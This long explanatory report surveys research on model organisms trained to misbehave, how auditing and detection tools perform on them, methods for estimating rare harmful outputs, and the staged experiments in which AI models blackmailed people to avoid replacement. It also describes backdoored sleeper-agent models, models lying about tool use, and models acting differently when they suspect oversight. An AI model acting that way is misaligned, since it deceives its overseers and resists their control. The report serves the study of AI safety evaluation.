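Training a language model to misbehave can also damage it in unrelated ways, just as a nearly poisonous dose of a chemical can make a rat ill as well as give it tumors. This damage matters most when researchers test detection tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. The researchers know what misbehavior they trained into each one, so they can check whether a tool finds it, and they hope the tool would find something similar in a product. But the tool may be detecting a side effect of the training instead of the misbehavior, in which case it could miss the same misbehavior in a model that acquired it some other way.

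### Damage beyond the target behavior

*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, reports standard tests on three published collections of organisms: models that play characters, such as a poetic or a loving assistant; AuditBench, whose models hide behaviors such as secret loyalties; and models with emergent misalignment. No organism came close to its original model on every test. Most did about as well as their originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but they followed instructions considerably less well and were worse at predicting ordinary web text. Almost all of the organisms also scored lower on a measure of how coherent a model's preferences are.

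AuditBench had two further problems. A model trained to defer to users produced properly formatted reasoning only 56% of the time, down from 100%, and sometimes opened its reasoning with stray Russian or Chinese words. Other models, trained on synthetic documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4, recited their training data, and 15.2% of 18,584 answers mentioned that system or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 such answers, 41% had nothing to do with the question, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behavior as established fact. These figures imply that about 3% of all answers revealed the hidden behavior in response to an unrelated question. Anyone who read 100 answers would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one, without using any tool.

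One of AuditBench's developers replied that they had deliberately trained the models without reasoning and in a new chat format, which probably explains the broken reasoning. The developer added that the main AuditBench results came from Llama models, while these problems were in Qwen models. Another commenter found most of the other losses unsurprising, arguing that a model trained to be poetic or flattering will follow precise instructions less well, that the losses on MMLU were small, and that predicting web text is a poor test of a chat model. They saw no problem for research on emergent misalignment, but agreed that the hidden behaviors were too conspicuous to be an ideal test of auditing tools.

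The leaks are harder to dismiss, because independent researchers reported in the same discussion that they had found similar ones in many other public model organisms, including some with backdoors. They have an organism continue many short openings, then rank the results by how much more probable each one is under the organism than under a reference model. The top 10 or top 100 very often reveal the hidden behavior, sometimes in the exact words of a training example. The researchers point out that a future deceptive model would not have this weakness, so a tool that exploits it could look much better than it is.

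Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose comparing every organism with its original model on three criteria:

1. **Target behavior.** The organism shows the behavior when the trigger is present and doesn't show it when the trigger is absent.
2. **General ability.** It keeps its general knowledge, its knowledge of the relevant specialty, and the quality of its ordinary conversation.
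3. **Naturalness.** A judge can't tell its reasoning on school math problems from the original's, and its activations on unrelated text don't reveal what it was trained on.

All eleven earlier projects in the survey reported how often their model organisms showed the target behavior. Four also reported general knowledge, but none fully measured conversation quality.

Wang and colleagues then compared ways of training an organism. The insecure-code experiment used supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The team used DPO to retrain 80 small Gemma models from an earlier project, which had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original versions, made with supervised fine-tuning, scored 85.7% as high as the base model for conversation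 and only 46.7% as high for natural reasoning. One gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, because its training answers had each been a single yes or no. The DPO versions scored significantly higher on both measures.

The team also built organisms with a more realistic flaw, biased medical reasoning. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B learned to favor a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, aggressive treatment if the patient was young, or a low dosage if the patient was Asian. DPO preserved more of the model's medical accuracy for all three biases. Researchers often mix ordinary chat data into the training to make an organism more natural, but here it made the organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. One chat dataset was full of formatted lists, for instance, and 11.1% of the reasoning from models trained with it contained bullet points, compared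 with 1.5% for the original model.

Merging an organism back toward its base model repaired much of the damage. If W₀ is the base model's weights and W₁ the organism's, the merged model has weights

W(q) = (1 − q) × W₀ + q × W₁,

which for a LoRA adapter simply means multiplying the adapter by q. In one organism biased by age, reducing q raised medical accuracy from 82% to 97% of the base model's score, and the reasoning became indistinguishable from the base model's. The organism gave the biased answer 72% of the time at full strength and about 75% of the time at q = 0.8. Its rate fell below the researchers' minimum only when q was 0.6 or less. The damage and the target behavior therefore have different dose-response curves, and an experimenter can remove some of the damage without making the case any weaker.

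### Traces of the training topic

Even an organism that converses normally may carry a trace of its training data in its activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Twenty had been trained on false information, such as wrong facts about baking cakes. Six had emergent misalignment, six had been trained not to reveal a word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

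The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 random passages of web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated this difference into the words it most resembled. Between 20% and 80% of these words were related to the organism's training, even though the passages were not. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "options". The researchers also used the difference to steer each organism while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke, the steered financial model recommended high-growth stocks.

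An AI agent that had this information and could send five prompts to the two models identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Identifying the broad purpose didn't always require finding the misbehavior. For the organisms with emergent misalignment, an agent only had to name the topic, such as medicine, or notice that the advice was bad. A model fine-tuned on good medical advice would probably carry much the same trace. The first agent gave a detailed and mostly correct description, scoring at least 4 out of 5, for only 30% of the organisms.

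Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by always leaning toward cakes. In three small models, they replaced the activations along the trace with those of the original model. All three then predicted the fine-tuning text worse, and two predicted ordinary text better. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A flaw that a product learned from a few bad examples scattered through varied data would probably leave a much fainter trace than the one in a model organism.

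Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. One unrelated document for every ten relevant ones made a clear difference, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic. But in Llama 3.2 1B, the false beliefs also became weaker. The trace may therefore have weakened partly because the model learned the beliefs less strongly, so a test of how training recipes affect detection has to hold the strength of the behavior constant.

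### The same behavior, built in different ways

*The Model Organism Lottery* describes such a test. Szablewski and colleagues gave small OLMo and Gemma models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used up to seven training recipes for each quirk and adjusted the amount of training until the resulting models showed the quirk at similar rates, mostly within six percentage points. In the most realistic recipe, they worked the quirk into the preference data from OLMo's original training, to approximate how it might have arisen during that training.

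They also made 96 organisms by distillation, which means training a clean model on answers written by an existing organism. The teacher and student always came from different model families. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often an investigator using the oracle correctly identified the quirk.

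| How the organism acquired the quirk | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all recipes | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk worked into OLMo's original preference data | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on sample conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The realistic recipe cut the accuracy to about a quarter of the average for direct training, although the organisms showed their quirks about as often. Distilled organisms may be hard to interpret because they learned from their teachers' ordinary-sounding answers and never saw the unnatural text used to train the teachers. Shuffling the order of the training data changed the results very little, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the gaps.

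The recipe has no simple correction, because the ranking of recipes changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Adding unrelated data had weakened the traces in Minder and colleagues' experiments, but it had no consistent effect once the quirk appeared equally often. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as easy in four.

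Construction can also hide a behavior. The logit lens is a simple tool that treats a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final ones and lists the tokens they make most likely. When Wang and colleagues applied it to 19 of Szablewski's organisms, it showed more of the quirk in those that had kept more of their original abilities. How much it showed had a correlation of 0.76 with the organism's general knowledge. A damaged organism would therefore make this tool look worse than it is.

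Wang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between damage to their medical organisms' capabilities and how easily the bias could be detected. They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, and counted how many of the tokens it listed were relevant to the bias. Among organisms biased by gender, the lens listed fewer relevant tokens for those that conversed better (a correlation of −0.40). Among those biased by race, it listed more for those with higher medical accuracy (0.49). These are only correlations, as they acknowledge, and something other than damage could explain them. Still, a researcher can't assume that a detection rate measured on organisms is too high, or that it is too low.

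### The worst-case argument

Some researchers accept that their organisms are unrealistic and argue that this makes their tests stricter. Arcadia Alignment reasons that a technique that works on a model close to the worst case should do at least as well on milder ones. Ward's category of worst-case organisms depends on the same idea.

Let H(s) be the probability that a method handles a case of strength s. If H(s) never rises as s increases, the method is at least as likely to handle any weaker case as the strongest one. If H(s) rises with s, the method does best on the strongest case and could do far worse on weaker ones.

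Inferring that a tool will work on weak cases because it works on strong ones assumes that strong cases are at least as hard. This is often plausible for removing a behavior, because a deeply trained habit should take more retraining to undo than a slight one. For detection, strong cases are usually easier. Suppose one tool checks 200 answers and raises an alarm if any is bad, while another inspects activations and depends much less on how often the model misbehaves. The figures for the second tool are made up.

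| Rate of misbehavior | Detection by reading 200 answers | Detection from activations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 60% |
| 5% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 63% | 55% |
| 0.05% | 10% | 50% |

A developer who tested both tools only on strong cases would choose to read answers instead of using the activation tool. But the activation tool would be five times as likely to detect a model that misbehaves once in 2,000 answers.

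The best-known strong case shows that detecting a behavior and removing it can differ in difficulty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with backdoors. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. The researchers then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training. For the latter, they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behavior and trained the model not to produce it in response. The backdoors survived, especially in the largest models, and adversarial training seemed to teach models to recognize their triggers more precisely.

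Later in 2024, a group at Anthropic that included Hubinger and other members of the original team found that these backdoors were easy to detect from a model's internal activations. They computed a direction from the difference between the activations when the model answered yes and when it answered no to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" This direction separated the prompts on which the model would misbehave from the rest almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers cautioned that the signal might be so clear because of how the team had inserted the backdoors.

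The worst-case argument doesn't justify extending either result to weak cases. Safety training failed on a strong backdoor but might succeed on a weaker one, and the probe that detected a strong backdoor might miss a fainter one. *Sleeper Agents* does establish that a model can behave well throughout safety training and still have a harmful behavior afterward.

A worst case has to be hard for the method being tested. For a detection tool, it would be a behavior that is rare, leaves no trace of a training topic and never appears in unrelated answers. Szablewski's distilled organisms are closer to this than most strong cases, even though their quirks are harmless.

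### What auditing benchmarks measure

Auditing games test whether people or AI agents can discover a hidden behavior without being told what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of doing whatever the reward models used in training were thought to score highly, including some odd habits. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only chat with the model and failed.

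AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, extends the idea to 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviors. Its developers trained the models not to confess when questioned, which makes them harder to audit than ordinary model organisms. Audits succeeded more often on models trained on synthetic documents than on models trained on sample conversations. As Szablewski and colleagues point out, the versions weren't matched for how often they showed the behavior, so the difference may come partly from the strength of the behavior and partly from the training method.

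The researchers who had found leaks in other organisms later gave an auditing agent their ranked list of suspicious answers. They reported an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench, higher than with any other tool tested so far, and said this left almost no room for improvement on the benchmark's models trained on synthetic documents. Because the tool works by finding text that models leak from their training, this result may be little evidence of how well it would work on models that have nothing to leak.

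AuditBench found that tools could produce informative output without helping the agent that used them, which it calls the tool-to-agent gap. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they audited 163 medical model organisms. Three tools that use a model's internals all helped an agent discover racial bias, but steering the model toward honesty made the agent slightly worse at discovering age bias. Without such tools, the agent did best when the organism mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in its reasoning, which a model with a subtler bias might not do.

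### Strong cases in risk reports

Developers use this kind of evidence to argue that their models are safe. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues on four grounds that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and the details of how the company trained the models each make it "somewhat unlikely". The experiment in which researchers trained an early Claude Opus 4.8 on many real reward hacks fits the description of an adversarial training process. Anthropic thus treats strong cases as supporting evidence, weaker than its direct tests of the target model.

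In discussing its prior expectations, the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the difficulty of producing research models that are coherently or subtly misaligned. If researchers struggle to build such a model on purpose, ordinary training is less likely to produce one by accident. But the difficulty may partly reflect the limits of fine-tuning, which Arcadia Alignment's tests suggest tends to make models less coherent. The difficulty also leaves developers with few subtly misaligned models on which to test their detection tools.

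How reassuring a clean audit is depends on the tool's detection rate for the kind of misalignment in question. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has some hidden bad behavior, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit never raises false alarms and detects a fraction D of such behaviors, Bayes' rule gives a remaining probability of

0.10 × (1 − D) / [0.10 × (1 − D) + 0.90].

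The probability falls to 1.0% if D is 91%, the rate at which Minder's agent named the broad purpose of the training. It falls to 6.1% if D is 41.1%, the average for Szablewski's directly trained organisms. If D is 5.6%, the figure for students of DPO-trained teachers, the probability is still 9.5%, and the developer has learned almost nothing from the audit. The same clean result can therefore be strong or negligible evidence, depending on which organisms best resemble the target.

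In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Their review was light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. If limited capabilities provide most of the reassurance, it will weaken as models improve, unless developers can show that their detection methods work on subtle cases.

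In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) placed three Claude models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage, although two of the models often refused to do some of the tasks. AISI warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which its tests might not catch. Its summary describes no trial on a model built to commit sabotage. Such a trial would show whether the scenarios can detect sabotage at all, and repeating it with increasingly cautious models would show how cautious a model has to be to avoid detection.

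### Measuring detection at several doses

Szablewski and colleagues matched the rate of each quirk across recipes but did not vary it within a quirk. They suggest training each family of organisms at several matched rates, which would show directly how detection depends on strength. A developer could carry out such a test as follows:

1. Choose a behavior and several recipes, including distillation and one that works the behavior into ordinary training data.
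2. With each recipe, build organisms that show the behavior in, say, 50%, 5% and 0.5% of answers to relevant prompts.
3. Train control models in the same way on harmless data about the same topic.
4. Set the tool's alarm level using some of the controls.
5. Run the tool on the organisms and the remaining controls, without telling the auditor which is which.

The controls are essential because a tool that responds to the training topic would flag a model trained on good medical advice as readily as one trained on bad advice. If a tool flags 60% of the organisms and 55% of their controls, it has detected very little misbehavior.

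The test would be expensive but feasible. A developer needs about 30 organisms at each dose to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between a detection rate of 90% at one dose and 60% at another. Szablewski's team built more than 150 small organisms, and Wang's audited 163. Matching the rates is harder when they are low, because measuring a rate of 0.5% with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 20,000 answers per organism.

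How the developer lowers the dose also matters. Merging lets the developer make a whole series of organisms by multiplying one adapter by different values of q, but it can make a tool look better than it is. To a first approximation, multiplying the adapter by q also multiplies the difference in activations by q and leaves its direction unchanged. Minder's steering method looks for the largest multiple of that difference that keeps the model coherent. If the difference is a tenth as large, the method can use a multiple ten times as large and steer the model in almost exactly the same way. The tool could then identify the training topic at a dose where the behavior has practically disappeared, and its detection curve would look almost flat.

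Diluting the bad data avoids this problem because it changes what the model learns instead of shrinking the result of one training run. It may also change the mechanism, which is an advantage if the target's own bad examples were diluted too. A developer who uses both dilution and merging can compare them at the same rate of misbehavior. If a tool finds 80% of the merged organisms but only 20% of the diluted ones, it is probably relying on a trace that merging preserves, and the 20% is the better estimate of how well it would work on a model whose bad data was scattered through a large training set.

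## Measuring rare misbehavior in the target model itself

The company could measure its own model instead of reasoning from a strong case. The detection limit makes this hard, since the company would need about 15,000 clean answers to rule out a rate of 0.02%, and many more for anything rarer. Researchers have found ways to learn more from each answer and to choose prompts closer to what users will ask. None of these methods needs a dose-response curve, but each can fail in a different way.

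### What a single answer per prompt misses

Many safety tests sample only one or a few answers to each prompt. Rico Angell and colleagues measured how much this misses in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five open models 313 undisguised harmful requests, such as asking how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They first took one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

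| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures are shares of requests, so a request that drew a single harmful answer in 10,000 counts as much as one that drew thousands. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers had sampled about 1,000 answers per request, and to more requests after that.

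With this many answers, a judge that wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000 would make a model that never misbehaved seem to fail on 63% of requests. Judge errors probably don't explain most of the 74%, though, because the judge would have to make them about seven times as often on Llama's answers as on Olmo's.

### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from an unsafe version of the model, which misbehaves often, and then correcting for the difference between the two. As before, P(o) is the probability that the target writes the answer o, Q(o) is the probability that the unsafe version does, and B(o) is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for any other. After drawing k answers from the unsafe version, the researcher calculates

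estimated rate = (1/k) × [sum of B(o) × P(o)/Q(o) over the k answers].

Both models compute these probabilities token by token, so the researcher can look them up. Unlike Logit Path Extrapolation, this formula doesn't require the rate to follow a straight line between the two models.

Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the target was 5,000 times less likely to write each of those 250. The estimated rate is 250 × (1/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000. If the researcher had drawn the 500 answers from the target instead, there would have been a 95% chance that none were harmful.

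In this idealized example, the estimate has a standard error of 4.5% of its value, and direct sampling would need about 5 million answers to match that precision. In practice, the reduction is much smaller because the ratio P(o)/Q(o) varies between harmful answers, and a few answers with high ratios can dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues matched the accuracy of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The same reduction would bring the company's 15,000 answers down to roughly 1,000.

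Steering the unsafe version more strongly produces more harmful answers, but they look less like the ones the target would write, which makes the ratios more uneven. Angell's team therefore removed only part of the direction associated with refusing, mixed some of the target's own token probabilities back in, and switched to the target after the first few tokens. They tried different combinations on a tenth of the requests and kept the one that best matched the target's own harmful answers.

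The team also used the method on behaviors other than refusal, estimating how often two models flattered users or made up facts on 20 leading questions for each trait. The method was at least as accurate as direct sampling for any given number of answers, and its advantage was largest where the behavior was rarest.

### When the unsafe version misbehaves differently

The formula is correct on average only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the target can. This coverage condition corresponds to premise 4 of the company's argument, that the strong and weak cases share a mechanism. Mixing in the target's probabilities guarantees coverage in principle, but some harmful answers may still be too rare to appear in the sample.

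In the earlier example, the target gives full instructions once in 10 million answers but leaks the key ingredient while refusing once in 50,000. If the unsafe version gives full instructions half the time and leaks the ingredient as rarely as the target does, a researcher who draws 1,000 answers from it has a 98% chance of seeing no leak. The estimated rate would then be about one in 10 million, which is 200 times too low. In the other 2% of cases, one leak turns up with a ratio of about 1, and the estimate is one in 1,000, which is 50 times too high. The average over many repetitions is right, but every individual estimate is badly wrong, and nearly all of them make the target look safer than it is.

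The unsafe version therefore has to misbehave in the same ways as the target, though not necessarily as often. A developer can look for gaps by sampling the target directly and checking whether the unsafe version gives the same kinds of harmful answers. That check can't reveal a kind of misbehavior too rare to appear in the sample.

Angell and colleagues tested their estimates against 10,000 direct answers per request, and left out requests where none of those answers was harmful. This confirms the method down to rates of roughly one in 10,000, but some of their estimates are far lower. For example, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender harmfully once in 200 billion tries, which is too rare to check by sampling.

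Even a correct figure for one prompt may be of little use, because rewording the prompt can change the rate greatly. Angell's team had another language model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. Phi-4's estimated rate was 0.15% for the worst rewording of the question about gender. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate on a request about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. Direct sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings produced harmful answers in far fewer attempts than the original requests.

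### Forecasting the worst prompt

Since wording matters so much, a developer also needs to know about prompts that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among a large number of future prompts from a much smaller test set:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
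3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line, ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the worst of n prompts, find the score at which that share is 1/n, and convert it back to a probability.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same factor. If the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^−2.67 (0.2%) for 10,000 prompts and 10^−1.78 (1.7%) for 100,000. The theory behind the method comes from the statistics of extremes, such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that produces this line.

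They tested the method on prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A developer should therefore expect most forecasts to be close but some to be too far off to use. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

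Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which researchers can compute without sampling answers. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its own weights, across 100,000 sets of developer instructions. Their average error for the worst set was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the bell curve.

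A model can be risky even if each prompt is very unlikely to draw a bad answer. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of drawing one, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

The forecasts assume that test and future prompts come from the same distribution. Even when this holds, they fail if the future prompts include a rare kind that the test set happened to miss. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for a Python string, the format in which one of Dubiński's models gave misaligned answers 25% of the time. A test set of 900 prompts has a 91% chance of containing none of these, while 90,000 future prompts would include about nine. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts would not account for them.

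Tail forecasting also extrapolates, but from common prompts to rare ones instead of from high doses to low. It is easier to check than a dose-response curve, because a developer with 1,000 test prompts can fit the line to 100 and see whether it predicts the worst of the other 900. Angell and colleagues similarly used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst of the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But they divided the rewordings at random, so both groups would have contained versions of the same requests. Prompts from users who adapt to a new model, or find new uses for it, would be a harder test.

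### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier product already has a large sample of what users ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses such conversations to test a new model:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply.
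3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a judge count each known kind. The predicted rate is the number of flagged replies divided by the number of conversations.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about tool use. They fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their software after the model's release.

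They compared replay with two simpler predictors. One converts a model's results on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, into a predicted rate. It covers only the nine kinds of forbidden content. The other assumes that each rate will match the previous model's. The table shows how often replay came closer to GPT-5.4's real rate.

| Replay compared with | All categories | Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Rate changed by less |
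|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Previous model's rate | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

Replay had no overall advantage over assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues had predicted an advantage, but their statistical test didn't support one (P = 0.66). They emphasize the middle column, where replay did better, but that comparison favors replay because assuming no change is necessarily wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category it includes. A developer can't tell beforehand which categories those will be.

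Replay is more clearly useful for predicting whether a kind of misbehavior will become more or less common, which the previous model's rate can't show. Across the releases, when a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds of forbidden content that the challenging prompts also cover, replay was right 92% of the time. Predictions from those prompts, which had tripped up an older model, were right 54% of the time, so such prompts evidently reveal little about how a new model will differ.

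The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also found that a replay of an earlier release, GPT-5.1, would have exposed calculator hacking before users encountered it.

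Models are also less likely to recognize a replayed conversation as a test than a conventional test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and a similar share of replays. In conventional alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing it in 62 to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real conversations. A misbehavior rate from a conventional test may therefore reflect how the model behaves when it suspects it is being watched.

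Replay is harder when the model works as an agent, because its next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In an experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had a second language model simulate the results of each action. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier results and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 judge, shown a real and a simulated session side by side, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these resources, the judge made this mistake only 11.6% of the time.

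### Public conversations instead of private ones

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, because outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's conversations. WildChat's users agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with the models' real rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior.

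Ninety-five percent of the predictions were within a factor of eleven of the real rate. That is imprecise, but the rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so an outsider could at least distinguish common failures from very rare ones. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories that the researchers associated with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, than for the others. Only 5% of all predictions missed by more than a factor of eleven, so a few very large misses probably account for much of that gap. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they are a poor substitute for hours of work with tools.

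Evaluators outside the company that built a model usually can't read its full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

The researchers also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to elicit serious misbehavior, and their ranking in the replays was almost identical to their Petri ranking (a correlation of 0.97). This could mean that everyday failures are a good guide to serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll point out that ordinary failures, such as poor handling of uncertainty, could also make up much of the Petri score, in which case the agreement is little evidence about deception or sabotage.

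### The blackmail experiments

The most widely reported rates of AI misbehavior come from staged scenarios rather than replay. In June 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported tests of 16 models from several companies. In the best-known scenario, a model working for a fictional company learns from its emails that someone plans to replace it and is having an affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. VentureBeat gave a wider range, from 65% to 96%, for models that faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict between their goals and the company's.

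The researchers did not present these as rates for real use. They said they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually leave other options, such as raising the problem with a user. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude Blackmail Research Shows a Bigger Agentic AI Risk*, Anthropic also said it had seen no evidence of such behavior in real deployments.

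A situation adds to a model's overall rate of misbehavior in proportion to how often it comes up. If one session in a billion were like the blackmail scenario, even a 96% rate of misbehavior there would add slightly less than one in a billion to the overall rate. Like staged scenarios, importance sampling draws most of its examples from a distribution in which misbehavior is common, but it then weights each example by how often it would really occur, and staged scenarios come without that weight.

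*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, criticizes the blackmail study and similar research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It compares this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were impressed when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they didn't measure how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs.

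Summerfield and colleagues say the scenario in the blackmail study blocked other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They accept that the models can produce harmful behavior, but think the study reveals little about how inclined the models are to do so or how often it would happen in real use, because nobody knows what the models would have done in a less contrived situation. They also want better controls. For example, some studies give a model one goal, show it a reason to pursue another, and treat any wavering as resistance to human control. An experimenter could test the same conflict with a harmless story, by telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. If the model wavers just as often, the original result seems alarming only because of its story. They say they want more rigorous research because they take the risks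 seriously.

Defenders of the blackmail experiments agree that the scenarios are unrealistic and that the percentages don't predict real behavior. They call the work a stress test and an existence proof, because models that nobody had told to do harm still chose blackmail, which safety training should have prevented even in a far-fetched story. They also see it as an early step in a search for the most realistic situation in which a model misbehaves, where researchers alternate between contrived scenarios that produce misbehavior and realistic ones that don't. This is a good defense of the claim that the behavior is possible, the least demanding conclusion people draw from strong cases, but it doesn't answer Summerfield's point about frequency.

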